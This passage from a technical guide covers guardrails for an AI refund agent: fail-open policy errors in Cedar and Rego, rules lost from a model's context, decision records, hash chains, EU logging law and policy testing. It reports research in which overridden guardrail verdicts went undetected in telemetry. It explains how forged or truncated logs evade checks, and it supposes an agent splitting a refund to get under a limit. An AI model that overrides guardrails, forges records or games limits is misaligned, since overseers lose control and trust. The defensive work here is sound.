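The designers' argument is strong against denying a request on any error, but weaker against denying it only when a forbid rule fails. Cedar first compares the request with the user, action and resource named in the rule, and this comparison cannot cause an error. It evaluates the rule's conditions only if all three match. A broken fraud rule for refunds can therefore fail only on refunds, and order lookups would continue. A broken forbid rule that names no action could still stop everything, which is a good reason to name the action in each rule.

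Cerbos has skipped failed rules in the same way. In its July release note, Cerbos (2026) announced that the next version would treat an error in a deny rule as if the rule applied. That version came out in August with a strict mode instead, which is off by default. Olivier points out that upgrading therefore changes nothing until a customer turns strict mode on. Existing customers avoid sudden refusals, but Cerbos still skips failed deny rules for anyone who keeps the default.

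The strict mode is also broader than the original plan. According to Cerbos' *Engine block*, an error in any rule's condition denies the actions the rule applies to, even if the rule would have allowed them. Suppose the shop adds a second permit for regular customers and misspells a field in it. Strict mode would refuse all refunds, including those the first permit covers. The July plan would have paid those refunds and still blocked refunds when the fraud rule failed, so it fits the shop better. In *xds/rbac*, a change to the access-control engine in gRPC-Go, a library for calls between programs, the safe default when a comparison fails likewise depends on whether the rule allows or denies.

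### Closing the gap

When the flag is missing, no rule can distinguish a flagged order from an unflagged one, so the shop has to pay both or refuse both. Based on the invented figures in the outage example, refusing both costs less.

Default deny helps, but it only protects against missing permissions. In Rego, policy writers set it with the `default` keyword, which Styra's *Rego Keyword* recommends so that `allow` is false instead of undefined when a field is missing. Default deny doesn't help a policy that uses `not input.fraud_flag`, because a missing flag makes `allow` true and the default never applies.

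The fraud rule should instead require proof that the order is clean:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { context has fraudFlag && context.fraudFlag == false };
```

The test `context has fraudFlag` checks that the field exists. If the field is missing, the forbid applies and the engine denies the refund. A developer who only wants to get rid of the error might write `when { context has fraudFlag && context.fraudFlag == true }`. With that version, a missing flag makes the condition false, so the forbid doesn't apply and the engine allows the refund without reporting a problem.

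Another option is to fill in a default value before the engine runs, which works only if the value leads to a refusal. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents that can check tool calls with Cedar, has one example that meets this condition and one that does not. In the first, a user without a role gets the role "none", which matches no permit, so the engine denies the call. In the second, a missing environment becomes "unknown", and the policy permits deployment whenever the environment is not "production". Read literally, this policy permits a deployment when nobody has recorded where it is going. For the shop, a missing fraud flag should become true.

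A schema lists the fields of a request and their types, which lets a validator find many of these mistakes before the policy runs. One Cloud Please marks the admin-network field as optional, so the validator warns about a rule that reads it without checking that it exists. The validator also catches misspelled field names. If the shop marks the fraud flag as required, the validator accepts a rule that reads it directly, even though a live request might lack the flag. According to Cedar's security guide, validated policies are guaranteed to run without errors only if both the stored data and the request fit the schema. The enforcement point should therefore check each refund request against the schema and refuse it if the flag is absent.

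The enforcement point can also catch errors after the engine has answered. One Cloud Please suggests overriding an Allow if the response contains any errors. This takes only a few lines of code, but it has the same drawback as Cerbos' strict mode, since an error in an unrelated permit would block valid refunds. Cedar reports the ID of each failed rule, so the shop can override an Allow only when a forbid fails. LeanGuard instead denies on any error.

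Strands Agents also documents that it always denies the call when evaluation produces an error. Since Cedar itself returns Allow in the refund case, a buyer should confirm this by removing a field that a forbid rule reads. A separate setting covers failures in the code that fetches facts before the engine runs. By default, such a failure raises an exception, but the toolkit can be set to deny the call or let it proceed instead. Letting it proceed would pay the flagged refund without any check.

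Deferral is useful when the fact is likely to become available soon. The enforcement point holds the refund, reads the fraud table again after a few seconds, and asks the engine for a new verdict once it has the flag. The customer waits a little longer but isn't refused a valid claim. AARM sets conditions that trigger deferral. The hold still needs a deadline, after which the enforcement point refuses the refund, because retrying can't fix errors such as a misspelled field name.

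### Rules lost from a model's context

When a guardrail relies on a language model, an entire rule can go missing. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. At each step, other software assembles the context from instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages and tool results, and shortens older material that does not fit. If the refund rules are only in the prompt, the software may cut them to make room for other text.

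Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, describes three ways in which this software can damage a rule. It can drop the rule, summarise it into something weaker, or keep the wording but attach it to the wrong object. To measure the damage, Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded histories from two agent frameworks: 1,672 steps from AutoGen on customer-service tasks and 324 from OpenHands on programming tasks. The replay placed a rule either in the protected system instructions or in an ordinary early message, and then increased the pressure on the available space:

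ρ = (tokens of ordinary content) / (tokens of space left for it)

A token is a short piece of text, and above ρ = 1 the content no longer fits. In the tested configurations, the rule always survived when it was in the protected instructions. When it was an ordinary message under AutoGen's token-limited setting, it survived in only 15% of steps at ρ = 0.5 and in none from 0.75 upwards. Under OpenHands' rolling setting, it survived up to 0.75 and disappeared at 1. The highest ρ in the original recordings was only 0.113, so the experiment shows what overflow does to a rule but not how often overflow happens.

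Protecting the rules is not enough if they exceed the space reserved for them. A second experiment tested this in 48 cases. A rule is "active" at a given step if it could apply to the actions available at that step.

| Method | Continued with active rules missing | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in all rules | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Copy in only the active rules | 25 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Copy in only the active rules, with some extra space | 20 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
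| Pin the rules in a fixed place | 25 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Copy in all rules, after checking that they fit | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Copy in only the active rules, after checking that they fit | 0 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| Pin the rules, after checking that they fit | 0 of 48 | 25 of 48 |

The zeros follow from the design, because a system that stops whenever the rules don't fit cannot continue without them. The number of stops is the useful result. With all rules copied in, the system stopped in every case, including 23 where the active rules alone would have fitted. Santos-Grueiro's more elaborate design, ControlCapsule, was no safer than the simple check on active rules and stopped slightly more often (27 cases for its compact version).

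These counts describe the text prepared for a model, not how a model responded to it. In a separate test with five models, none of 90 runs produced a forbidden proposal. But the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of those runs, so the true rate of forbidden proposals under those conditions could still be as high as about 14%. The tool descriptions also contained hints about the policy in every run. In a looser comparison on document tasks, 4 of 24 runs without the rule would have disclosed something forbidden, compared with none of 24 with the rule.

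A separate rule engine gives a shop some protection if the agent loses the fraud rule from its context. The agent may propose more forbidden refunds, but the engine still has the rule and refuses them. A language model that acts as judge has no second copy of the rules, and the ToolGuardian experiment showed that it keeps returning verdicts without them. The judge's software should therefore check before each call that all active rules fit in the judge's context, and refuse the refund if they don't.

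### Testing with one fact missing

The shop can find these gaps by removing one input at a time and recording the verdict. It should use the outage test setup and send the requests through the enforcement point, since the engine's Allow may be harmless if the enforcement point overrides it.

1. List every field that any rule reads, including fields that appear only in error messages. For the shop, these are the owner, the amount, the fraud flag and the approval.
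2. Choose requests that reach every rule: 150 euros on a clean order, 150 euros on a flagged order, 600 euros with an approval, and 1,200 euros. Send each one unchanged first and record the verdict.
3. Remove one field, send the request again, and restore the field. Repeat this for every field and every request.
4. Repeat step 3 with the field empty, with its name misspelled, with a value of the wrong type, and with its database unavailable.
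5. Break each rule in turn, for example by misspelling a field name in its condition, and send the original requests again.
6. For each run, record the verdict, the reported errors, and whether the payment service received a payment.

With four fields, four requests and five kinds of fault, steps 3 and 4 take 80 runs, which a script can finish in minutes. Values of the wrong type need their own runs because they may not cause an error. If the database returns the string "true" instead of the Boolean true, a Rego rule that tests `input.fraud_flag == true` does not apply, because the two values differ.

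Each test request has to reach the condition being tested. Cedar stops evaluating an "or" as soon as its first half is true. If a rule permits a refund when the amount is at most 200 euros or an approval exists, a missing approval therefore has no effect on a 150-euro refund. One Cloud Please gives an example of a rule with a misspelled field, where the mistake would go unnoticed in normal operation and the rule would fail only in an emergency, when it should let an administrator in.

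| Field removed | Request | Acceptable result | Failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud flag | 150 euros, flagged order | deny or defer | allow |
| Fraud flag | 150 euros, clean order | deny or defer | allow |
| Owner | 150 euros, clean order | deny or defer | allow |
| Amount | 1,200 euros | deny | allow |
| Approval | 600 euros, approved | deny or ask for approval | allow |
| Customer's name, used only in a message | 150 euros, flagged order | deny | allow |

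Removing a fact must never turn a denial into an allow. An allow that stays unchanged, as in the second row, also needs an explanation, because the engine can no longer confirm that the order is clean. In live operation, the shop can count every Allow returned with an error from a forbid rule. The count should be zero, and the first such Allow should alert somebody.

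## What a decision record must contain and how to check it

Three weeks after an agent refused a 150-euro refund, the customer asks why. The order had a fraud flag at the time, but the fraud team has since cleared it, and the shop has changed its refund policy twice. The shop can't explain the refusal from its current database or rules, so it has to rely on the decision record it stored at the time.

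### The record of one refusal

A usable record of this refusal could look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Record 48,213 of gateway 2, 5 October 2026, 14:02:09 UTC |
| Request | `refund`, order 7731, amount 150, reason "arrived broken" |
| Identities | Customer 2088 (from the login), refund agent release 12, conversation 90417 |
| Facts | Owner: customer 2088, read at 14:02:09. Fraud flag: true, set at 09:40, read at 14:02:09. Approval: none |
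| Policy version | Refund policy 31 with its fingerprint, and the release number of the rule engine |
| Deciding rule | `no-refund-on-flagged-order` |
| Verdict | Deny |
| Reason | Code `FRAUD_FLAG` |
| Outcome | Gateway sent nothing; payment service shows no refund at 14:10 |

The request must contain the exact arguments, because a summary such as "small refund" can't be checked against a limit. If a refund needed approval, the identities would include the employee who approved it, and the facts would include the exact proposal that the employee saw.

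The record gives two times for the fraud flag because a fact can be old even if the guardrail has just read it. If the shop copies its fraud flags from another system once an hour, a flag read a millisecond before the verdict may be 59 minutes out of date. Without the earlier time, a reviewer can't tell whether a payment went out because of a stale copy or a faulty rule.

After the attempt, the shop writes the outcome in the second entry, under the same record number. The AARM specification calls such records receipts and has its own list of fields for them.

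### What Open Policy Agent and Cedar store

Open Policy Agent can send a server a log entry for every decision. Cedar returns some diagnostics with each verdict and leaves it to the application to store them. The table compares the fields in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* with those in Cedar's response.

| Field | Open Policy Agent's log entry | Cedar's response |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The full input, unless masked | Not included |
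| Identities | Address of the program that asked; customer and agent only if they are in the input | Not included |
| Facts | Those in the input, and optionally the results of outside lookups | Not included |
| Age of the facts | Only if the input contains it | Not included |
| Policy version | Revision of each policy bundle | Not included |
| Deciding rule | IDs of the rules that succeeded, if their authors gave them IDs | IDs of the rules that determined the verdict |
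| Verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | No | No |

Open Policy Agent comes closer to a full record, but it lists every rule that has an ID and evaluated successfully, without marking which one decided the outcome. On the flagged order, the small-refund rule and the fraud rule can both succeed, so the entry can list both.

Cedar lists the rule that decided a request, but the list is empty if the request was denied because no permit covers it. Suppose the shop has one permit for refunds up to 200 euros and another for refunds up to 1,000 euros with an approval. A 600-euro refund without approval and a 1,200-euro refund then both get a denial with no rule listed, although the agent can fix only the first by asking an employee for approval.

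The enforcement point has to supply the missing fields, since it has the request and the facts. StrongDM's *Policy Evaluation and Authorization Information in Logs* shows what a product built around Cedar can add. Its sample entry has the user, action, resource and context, the file and line of each policy involved, and any evaluation errors. The decision in that entry is "allow", and one policy failed with "error parsing ip value".

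### Three ways to explain a refusal

The deciding rule tells the shop where to look in its policy. It doesn't tell anybody which part of the rule mattered or what would have led to a different verdict. For the shop's Cedar policy, the three explanations come out like this:

| Refused refund to the owner | Deciding rule | Conditions that blocked it | Smallest change that would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
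| 150 euros, flagged | Fraud rule | Flag is set | Clear the flag |
| 600 euros, no approval | None | Above 200; no approval | Get an approval, or lower the amount to 200 |
| 1,200 euros, no approval | None | Above 200; above 1,000; no approval | Lower the amount to 200 |
| 600 euros, flagged, no approval | Fraud rule | Flag is set; above 200; no approval | Clear the flag, and either get an approval or lower the amount to 200 |

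The last row shows that a record naming only the deciding rule can hide another reason for refusal. An employee who knows only that the fraud rule refused the refund will clear the flag, try again and get a second refusal.

Finding the conditions that blocked an action requires evaluating each part of a rule separately. Cedar's documentation does this by hand for a user, Jane, who wants to view another user's photo. One rule permits it. Another forbids viewing photos tagged "Private" unless the viewer owns them. The photo has that tag and Jane doesn't own it, so the second rule blocks her. Cedar's response would contain only that rule's ID.

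Some products store more, as in a sample log entry from Ping Identity, which sells access-control software. The entry includes the denial reason "Role does not equal teller or customer service rep", a decision tree, and an evaluation log that an administrator can load into a viewer. A denial reason like this is usually fixed text attached to the rule, so someone must update it whenever the rule changes. If the denial reason and the evaluation log conflict, the log is the better evidence.

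The smallest change is a small search problem. Let *x* be the request with its facts, and *C* a set of changes to them:

minimise |C| such that verdict(x with C applied) = allow

For the shop's policy, a program can try every possible case. The owner either matches or doesn't, the flag is set or not, an approval exists or not, and the amount falls into one of three ranges. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 cases, of which the policy allows three. The number of cases doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact, so a policy that depends on 30 of them needs a solver.

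The search treats all changes as equal, even though only the fraud team can clear a flag and nobody should change the owner to get a refund through. The shop should therefore mark which facts a customer or employee can legitimately change, and limit the search to those.

### Why a model's reason is weaker evidence

A rule trace comes from the same computation as the verdict, but a model's explanation is additional generated text that may not match the actual cause. For example, a model could output "the order is flagged" when the customer's tone caused the refusal.

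A written justification does not guarantee that a decision is correct or repeatable. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to diagnose faults in recorded agent runs and to support each answer by citing entries from the recording. The strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, always returned a readable answer, but its first choice was wrong for about three quarters of the faulty runs. When they ran it again with the most deterministic setting, its first choice differed in 48% of cases. The task was diagnosis, so the figures don't carry over directly to a judge of refunds, but wrong or inconsistent answers would also make a judge's record hard to use.

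A team that uses a model as a judge can test the reasons the model gives by changing only the fact it cites and running the judge again several times. If the verdict stays the same, that fact was not the only reason for it, and may not have been a reason at all. The decision record should contain the model's exact version, full prompt and full answer, and should label the written reason as the model's own text.

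### Masking personal data

Decision records accumulate personal data, and more people can usually read logs than the customer database. Open Policy Agent runs a masking policy on each entry before sending it. The policy can erase or overwrite a field, and the entry lists the fields the policy changed, so a reader can tell an erased password from one that was never there.

Masking the wrong field makes the verdict impossible to recompute, so the shop should decide field by field. No rule uses the customer's story about the kettle, so the shop can erase it. The ownership rule compares two customer numbers, and it still works if the shop always replaces a given number with the same unique pseudonym, such as a hash made with a secret key. (According to Open Policy Agent's documentation, cryptography in a masking policy takes time because the policy runs on every entry.) The amount and the fraud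 flag have to stay readable because the rules test their values.

Automatic scanners can miss sensitive data in decision records. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that packs everything an agent did in one run into a sealed folder, called a capsule. Before sealing the capsule, the recorder removes secrets that match known patterns and scans the result again, but the scanner misses passwords, several kinds of access token and personal data in general. The recorder also stores full prompts and responses even at its "minimal" level, so users have to treat every capsule as if it contains customer conversations.

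### What the agent should be told

The agent needs much less information than the record contains, only enough to know what to do next. If the gateway returns "refused: fraud flag", the agent may pass that on to the person trying to defraud the shop. If it returns "this refund would pass at 200 euros", the agent could split a 600-euro refund into three payments.

The agent needs only a fixed code that means final refusal, approval needed, or try again later. It can then tell the customer that an employee will look into it. The code should come with a reference number. Open Policy Agent includes the log entry's ID in its answer, and if the gateway passes it on, the employee who takes over can use it to open the full record, including the flag that the agent never saw.

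A vaguer answer may leave an honest customer without an explanation, and an agent that doesn't know why a call failed may try variants of it. The code should therefore be specific for an unapproved refund, where there is little to hide, but stay vague for a flagged order, where explaining would hurt the shop more.

### Checking that no record is missing

Logs can lose entries. Open Policy Agent discards them when they arrive faster than a configured rate, and administrators can write rules that drop whole classes of decisions. By default, NovaFabric lets the agent continue when the recorder fails and notes the gap in a separate file inside the capsule. That default is sensible for debugging but not strict enough for refunds, because the shop shouldn't pay before the first entry is on disk.

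Numbering each gateway's records exposes any missing from the middle of the sequence, but it can't reveal an action the gateway never recorded. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) states the general limit that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it is placed.

The shop therefore has to compare its records with a list of effects that somebody else keeps, which for refunds is the payment provider's statement. The gateway sends the record number with each payment, and a script matches the two lists once a day.

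| Mismatch | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Payment without a record | The refund did not pass through the gateway, or the record is lost |
| Payment with a "deny" record | The gateway did not carry out the verdict |
| Two payments for one record | A retry after a crash or a lost reply |
| "Allow" record without a payment | The tool failed, or the payment is still under way |

Any entry in the first two rows should trigger an alarm. The last row will have entries every day, and they matter only if they stay there. Without a shared number, the script has to match by order and amount, so it can't distinguish a legitimate second refund from a repeated one. Other actions have to be checked against other records, such as the mail server's log for emails and the database's access log for lookups.

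### Whether telemetry reveals an overridden verdict

Many companies already collect telemetry, a running trace of every model call, tool call and message with its duration and result. Separate decision records would be less necessary if telemetry showed faults clearly. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does on five applications in which several agents work together, including an SQL assistant and a recruitment assistant.

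Zhang and colleagues put interceptors between the agents and everything the agents call, and injected one kind of fault per run. The ten kinds included a failing tool, a slow tool, a corrupted response, a request sent to the wrong agent, and a guardrail verdict changed to "pass". They ran five inputs per application under each condition, which gave 250 runs with a fault and 25 without. They removed all signs of the injection from the traces before giving the traces to the five models. Each model had to rank the possible faults and name the affected component.

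| Result | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| First choice is the right fault | 13.6–24.8% |
| First choice is the right component | 20–31% |
| Both right | 8–22% |
| Failing tool among the top three choices | 23–25 of 25 |
| Overridden guardrail verdict among the top three choices | 0–1 of 25 |

Random guessing would find the right fault in about 9% of runs. More data didn't help. DeepSeek-v4-pro reached 24.8% with a summary of one line per step and 21.6% with the full traces, which cost more than eight times as much. The models usually classified runs with an overridden verdict as normal.

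In a second test, three of the models also received a fault-free run of the same input. This considerably improved detection of some faults, but not of overridden verdicts. Zhang and colleagues explain that the untouched guardrail also returns "pass" on a harmless input, so the two runs look alike. That explanation seems to conflict with their quality check, which required each of these cases to contain a request that breaks the policy. If some of the inputs were harmless, the override changed nothing in those runs and no detector could have found it.

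The study also leaves out rule-based detectors and models trained for the task. Even so, its result for overridden verdicts is unsurprising, since a forged "pass" is a well-formed entry. The reader has to know that the request should have been refused to recognise the forgery, and a decision record can provide that information.

### Recomputing a verdict from the record

With a deterministic rule engine, an auditor can run the check again:

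verdict′ = engine(policy version, request, facts, time)

If the recomputed verdict differs from the stored one, something is wrong. If somebody had overridden the guardrail and paid the flagged refund, the record would contain a flag set to true, a policy that forbids refunds on flagged orders, and the verdict "allow". A script can find that contradiction without analyzing the conversation.

The test for reproducibility is to recompute the decision on a machine that can't reach the shop's systems. If the engine could reach the database, it might read today's fraud flag instead of the stored one, and the recomputation would succeed using the wrong facts.

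1. Copy the records of one day to the isolated machine, together with every policy version and engine release that they name.
2. Set the engine's clock to the time in each record, since some rules depend on the date.
3. Recompute the verdict and the deciding rule, and compare both with the record.
4. Sort the failures into different verdict, same verdict from a different rule, and not computable.

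The last group is likely to be the largest at first. Typical causes are a masked field that a rule reads, a policy version nobody kept, and a fact that the engine fetched itself during the check. Open Policy Agent can store the results of such lookups, but drops them when an entry would exceed the upload limit. An auditor would then have an entry that looks normal but can't be recomputed. The shop can avoid this by having the gateway gather all facts beforehand and pass them in with the request.

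A match shows that the stored verdict follows from the stored facts and rules. It doesn't show that the flag was right, and a forger who sets the flag to false and changes the verdict to fit leaves a record that still passes this check. Spot checks against the fraud table's history can catch this.

### Replaying a whole run

Recomputing the verdict doesn't explain why the agent proposed the refund in the first place. For that, somebody has to look at the whole run, and NovaFabric offers five ways to do so. Seyedkazemi Ardebili makes no promise that a hosted model will answer the same way twice, because providers change their models. Each mode instead has a stated guarantee:

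| Mode | Runs the agent again? | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | No | The recorded run can be read; works for every capsule |
| Semantic | No | A similarity score for the recorded responses, based on their wording |
| Exact | No | A report on whether the run meets the conditions for exact repetition |
| Mocked | Yes | The agent's program runs again and receives the recorded model and tool responses |
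| Intervention | Yes | The same with some responses changed, to see what would have happened; experimental |

Two of the names promise more than the modes do. "Exact" repeats nothing, and "semantic" compares text without regard to meaning.

Mocked replay is the useful kind for the refund agent. It stops with an error if the program sends the model a request that has no answer in the capsule, makes a tool call that doesn't match the recording, or leaves a recorded answer unused. A replay that finishes therefore followed the recorded exchange. A tool call without a recorded result could have real effects, so it runs live only if the operator has allowed that class of action. The replay reports network connections made outside these calls but doesn't block them, so a shop should cut off access to the payment service before starting the replay.

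Intervention passes changed model responses to the program, but changed tool responses only alter the written result. An investigator therefore can't use it to find out what the agent would have done if the order lookup had returned a different customer.

Mocked replay also doesn't work for every capsule. A run recorded from inside an agent framework has no command to rerun, and some tool results are stored only as fingerprints unless the user chose a fuller recording level. The evidence is documentation by the system's author, checked against the code. The report presents no new experiments, and the evaluation in a companion paper covers an earlier release that lacked the current tool replay method.

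### Detecting altered records

Recomputation and replay both assume that nobody has edited the files. A hash chain makes edits visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Each record's fingerprint includes the one before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || r_i)

Here r_i is the *i*-th record, || means "joined to", and h_0 is a fixed starting value. If somebody changes record 500, the values a checker recomputes from h_500 onward no longer match the original ones.

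The formula needs two precautions in practice. The shop has to fix one form for the record before hashing, because writing the same fields in a different order changes the fingerprint. It also has to keep two programs from appending at the same moment, because both may build on the same h_{i−1} and split the chain. Only the most recent release of NovaFabric's audit log has a lock to prevent this.

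The chain alone doesn't stop an intruder with write access, who can change record 500 and then recompute everything after it. Recomputing is fast, since by NovaFabric's figures for a related structure, a computer combines a million stored fingerprints in about 1.4 seconds. Deleting the last 20 records is even easier, because the remaining records form a valid shorter chain. The shop therefore has to deposit the latest h_n regularly somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as with another company or in storage that can't be overwritten. An intruder can then rewrite only what came after the last deposit.

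Only someone who holds a secret key can sign a record, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In Xu's fault trials, the runtime detected altered evidence only if it was sealed. NovaFabric combines signatures with two other proofs, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains the limits of each unusually clearly.

| Mechanism | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
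| Hash chain | The records match the deposited h_n | That every action has a record, or that the contents are true |
| Signature | Someone with the key signed exactly this content | Who that person was, when they signed, or that the content is true |
| Timestamp from an outside service | The content existed at that time, if the service is trustworthy | Anything about time if the checker doesn't know the service, since anyone can set one up |
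| Entry in an append-only log | The record has a fixed place among the others | Much by itself, if the log's owner is the only one who keeps its current state |

A key in a decision record does not by itself identify a person, which is easy to overlook. In earlier releases of NovaFabric, changing a protected label required a proposer and an approver, but the software created a key for any name it had not seen before. One person could therefore act as both by typing a second name. The current release accepts only keys that an operator has assigned to a known person. The shop's 600-euro refunds need the same rule, because without it the approver's name in the record is not evidence that a known person approved the refund.

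An intruder who takes over the gateway can sign forged records if the signing key is stored there. If the key is kept in a separate signing service, the intruder can forge only new records, and only while they have access. The daily comparison with the payment provider may still expose these forgeries.

Small errors in the mathematics can also weaken a seal. NovaFabric's log is a Merkle tree, which hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value is left. With three records, older versions filled the gap by using the third twice:

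root(a, b, c) = H(H(a || b) || H(c || c)) = root(a, b, c, c)

The final value was therefore the same whether the log contained the last record once or twice. The calculation for new logs includes the number of records. Another fault was in the checking software, where one of the system's web functions used to report altered evidence as valid.

A buyer should therefore test the checker with damaged copies of the records. One copy should have a changed amount, one should have two records swapped, one should be missing a record from the middle, one should be missing the last record, and one should contain a forged record signed with a new key. The checker should reject every copy, but it will need the deposited h_n to detect that the last record is missing.

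Hash chains conflict with the deletion of personal data, since erasing a record breaks every link after it. The shop can instead chain a fingerprint of each record and store the content separately. It can then delete the content and still verify the chain. The fingerprint should include a random value that the shop deletes along with the content. Otherwise, someone could recover a short record by trying likely contents until one matches.

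### What EU law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to monitoring it after its release, and to monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

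The 2026 Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, postponed the duty. Under the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026), it applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) published the amendment on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it took effect three days later.

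Refunds for kettles are not among the uses in Annex III, so the shop probably has no duty under Article 12, but a company whose agent screens job applicants probably has one. The article doesn't mention policy versions, deciding rules, hash chains or signatures, and a system could meet its wording with logs that don't let anyone recompute a verdict.

The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls also fail to meet the requirements of Article 12 when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that exists only on paper. For example, the record of a 600-euro refund can prove that an employee clicked "approve". To judge whether anybody actually reviewed the refund, the shop would need to store what was on the screen and how long it was displayed.

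## Testing and proving properties of a policy before release

A decision record helps the shop find a bad rule after a wrong refund. The shop can find many bad rules earlier, without moving money, by running the policy on invented requests. Misconfigured policies compromise systems more often than failed cryptography does, according to *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models*, a guideline from the US standards institute NIST (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017).

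Suppose version 12 of the refund policy has these two permits and the corrected fraud rule, which requires proof that the order is clean. Amounts are in cents because Cedar's basic numbers are integers.

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal && context.amount <= 20000 };

permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal && context.amount <= 100000
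       && context.approved };
```

A developer dislikes the repeated owner check and merges the permits for version 13:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal && context.amount <= 20000
       || context.amount <= 100000 && context.approved };
```

In Cedar, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the owner check now applies only to the first half. If an order has an approved refund, any customer can collect that refund. The rule is well formed, so it passes a syntax check.

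### Boundary tests and combinations

An example test pairs a request with the verdict the shop expects. The most useful amounts are the limits themselves and one cent either side. AWS's sample rule that excludes a refund of exactly $500 would pass tests at 450 and 550. For an unflagged order and its owner, the shop expects:

| Amount in euros | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| 199.99 | allow | allow |
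| 200.00 | allow | allow |
| 200.01 | deny | allow |
| 1,000.00 | deny | allow |
| 1,000.01 | deny | deny |

Version 13 passes all ten tests because the customer owns the order in each one. Repeating them with another customer and with a flagged order gives 40 tests, which expose the mistake.

Some policies depend on too many facts to test every combination. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods that Hu and colleagues cover, instead tests every combination of values for any two or three facts. Eight requests are enough to cover every pair among 30 yes-or-no facts. They could still miss a mistake like the one in version 13, which appears only when four conditions occur together: another customer, an approval, no flag and an amount of at most 1,000 euros.

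### Rule and condition coverage

Most teams pick their tests by hand, so they need to know what the tests left out. Rule coverage is the share of rules that applied in at least one test. Condition coverage is stricter and requires each condition to be true in one test and false in another. These seven tests achieve both in full, for version 12 and for version 13:

1. 150 euros to the owner, no approval: allow
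2. 600 euros to the owner, approved: allow
3. 600 euros to the owner, no approval: deny
4. 1,200 euros to the owner, no approval: deny
5. 150 euros to the owner, flagged order: deny
6. 150 euros to another customer, no approval: deny
7. 150 euros to the owner, fraud flag missing: deny

Version 13 passes all seven tests. Test 6 makes the owner check false, but the missing approval still blocks the payment, so the test never reaches the faulty combination. Measuring coverage can therefore reveal gaps in the tests, but even full coverage doesn't rule them out.

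### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks whether the tests would detect a mistake in the policy. A program creates a mutant, which is a copy of the policy with one small change, and runs the tests on it. If every test still passes, the tests don't detect the change. The table applies this method to version 12.

| Change to version 12 | Do the seven tests notice? | A request that exposes it |
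|---|---|---|
| "At most 200" becomes "less than 200" | No | 200 euros to the owner, no approval |
| Limit of 1,000 becomes 10,000 | No | 1,200 euros to the owner, approved |
| First permit loses its owner check | Yes | Test 6 |
| Second permit loses its owner check | No | 600 euros to another customer, approved |
| Second permit loses its approval check | Yes | Test 3 |
| Fraud rule removed | Yes | Test 5 |
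| Fraud rule no longer checks that the flag exists | Yes | Test 7 |

The tests detect four of the seven changes, and adding three more requests detects the other three. One of these requests, the approved refund to another customer, also detects the mistake in version 13. If the shop had run mutation tests on version 12, it would have had that test before the developer made the mistake.

Some mutants don't change any verdict. For example, if the second permit also required an amount above 200 euros, the first permit would still cover the smaller refunds. No test can detect such a change, so somebody has to recognise it as harmless and leave it out of the score.

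The same technique can grade automated checks. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) describe a test of their earlier system, which ran five structural checks on generated policies. When the researchers deliberately widened correct permissions, the checks caught only 9.2% of the changes. A rule that opens a patient's whole record instead of one identifier is still well formed, so structural checks can pass it.

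### Differential testing

All these tests assume that the engine evaluates rules correctly. Differential testing checks this by sending the same policy and requests to two implementations of the engine. If their verdicts differ, at least one is wrong, and testers don't have to work out the expected verdicts beforehand.

Cedar's developers keep a model of the language in Lean, which can check mathematical proofs, and a production engine in Rust. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how they run both on random inputs and compare the results. The shop can rely on their work for the engine and use the same method to test its own policy. An employee who hasn't seen the Cedar policy writes the three refund rules as a short program, and a script compares the program's decisions with the policy's on random refunds.

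Random requests find broad mistakes quickly but often miss narrow ones. Suppose the two programs disagree only on requests for exactly 200 euros without approval. If the script draws amounts evenly from one cent to 1,200 euros and sets each of the three yes-or-no facts by a coin toss, one request in 960,000 will expose the difference on average. Ten thousand requests would find it about 1% of the time. The script should therefore choose amounts near the limits more often.

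### Comparing two versions with a solver

Symbolic analysis avoids this problem by leaving the request's values unknown. It turns the policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Let *o* mean that the customer owns the order, *a* the amount in cents, *p* that an approval exists, and *c* that the fraud flag is present and false. The two versions become:

allow₁₂ = c ∧ o ∧ (a ≤ 20,000 ∨ (a ≤ 100,000 ∧ p))

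allow₁₃ = c ∧ ((o ∧ a ≤ 20,000) ∨ (a ≤ 100,000 ∧ p))

The question "does version 13 allow anything that version 12 denied?" is then:

∃ o, a, p, c : allow₁₃ ∧ ¬allow₁₂

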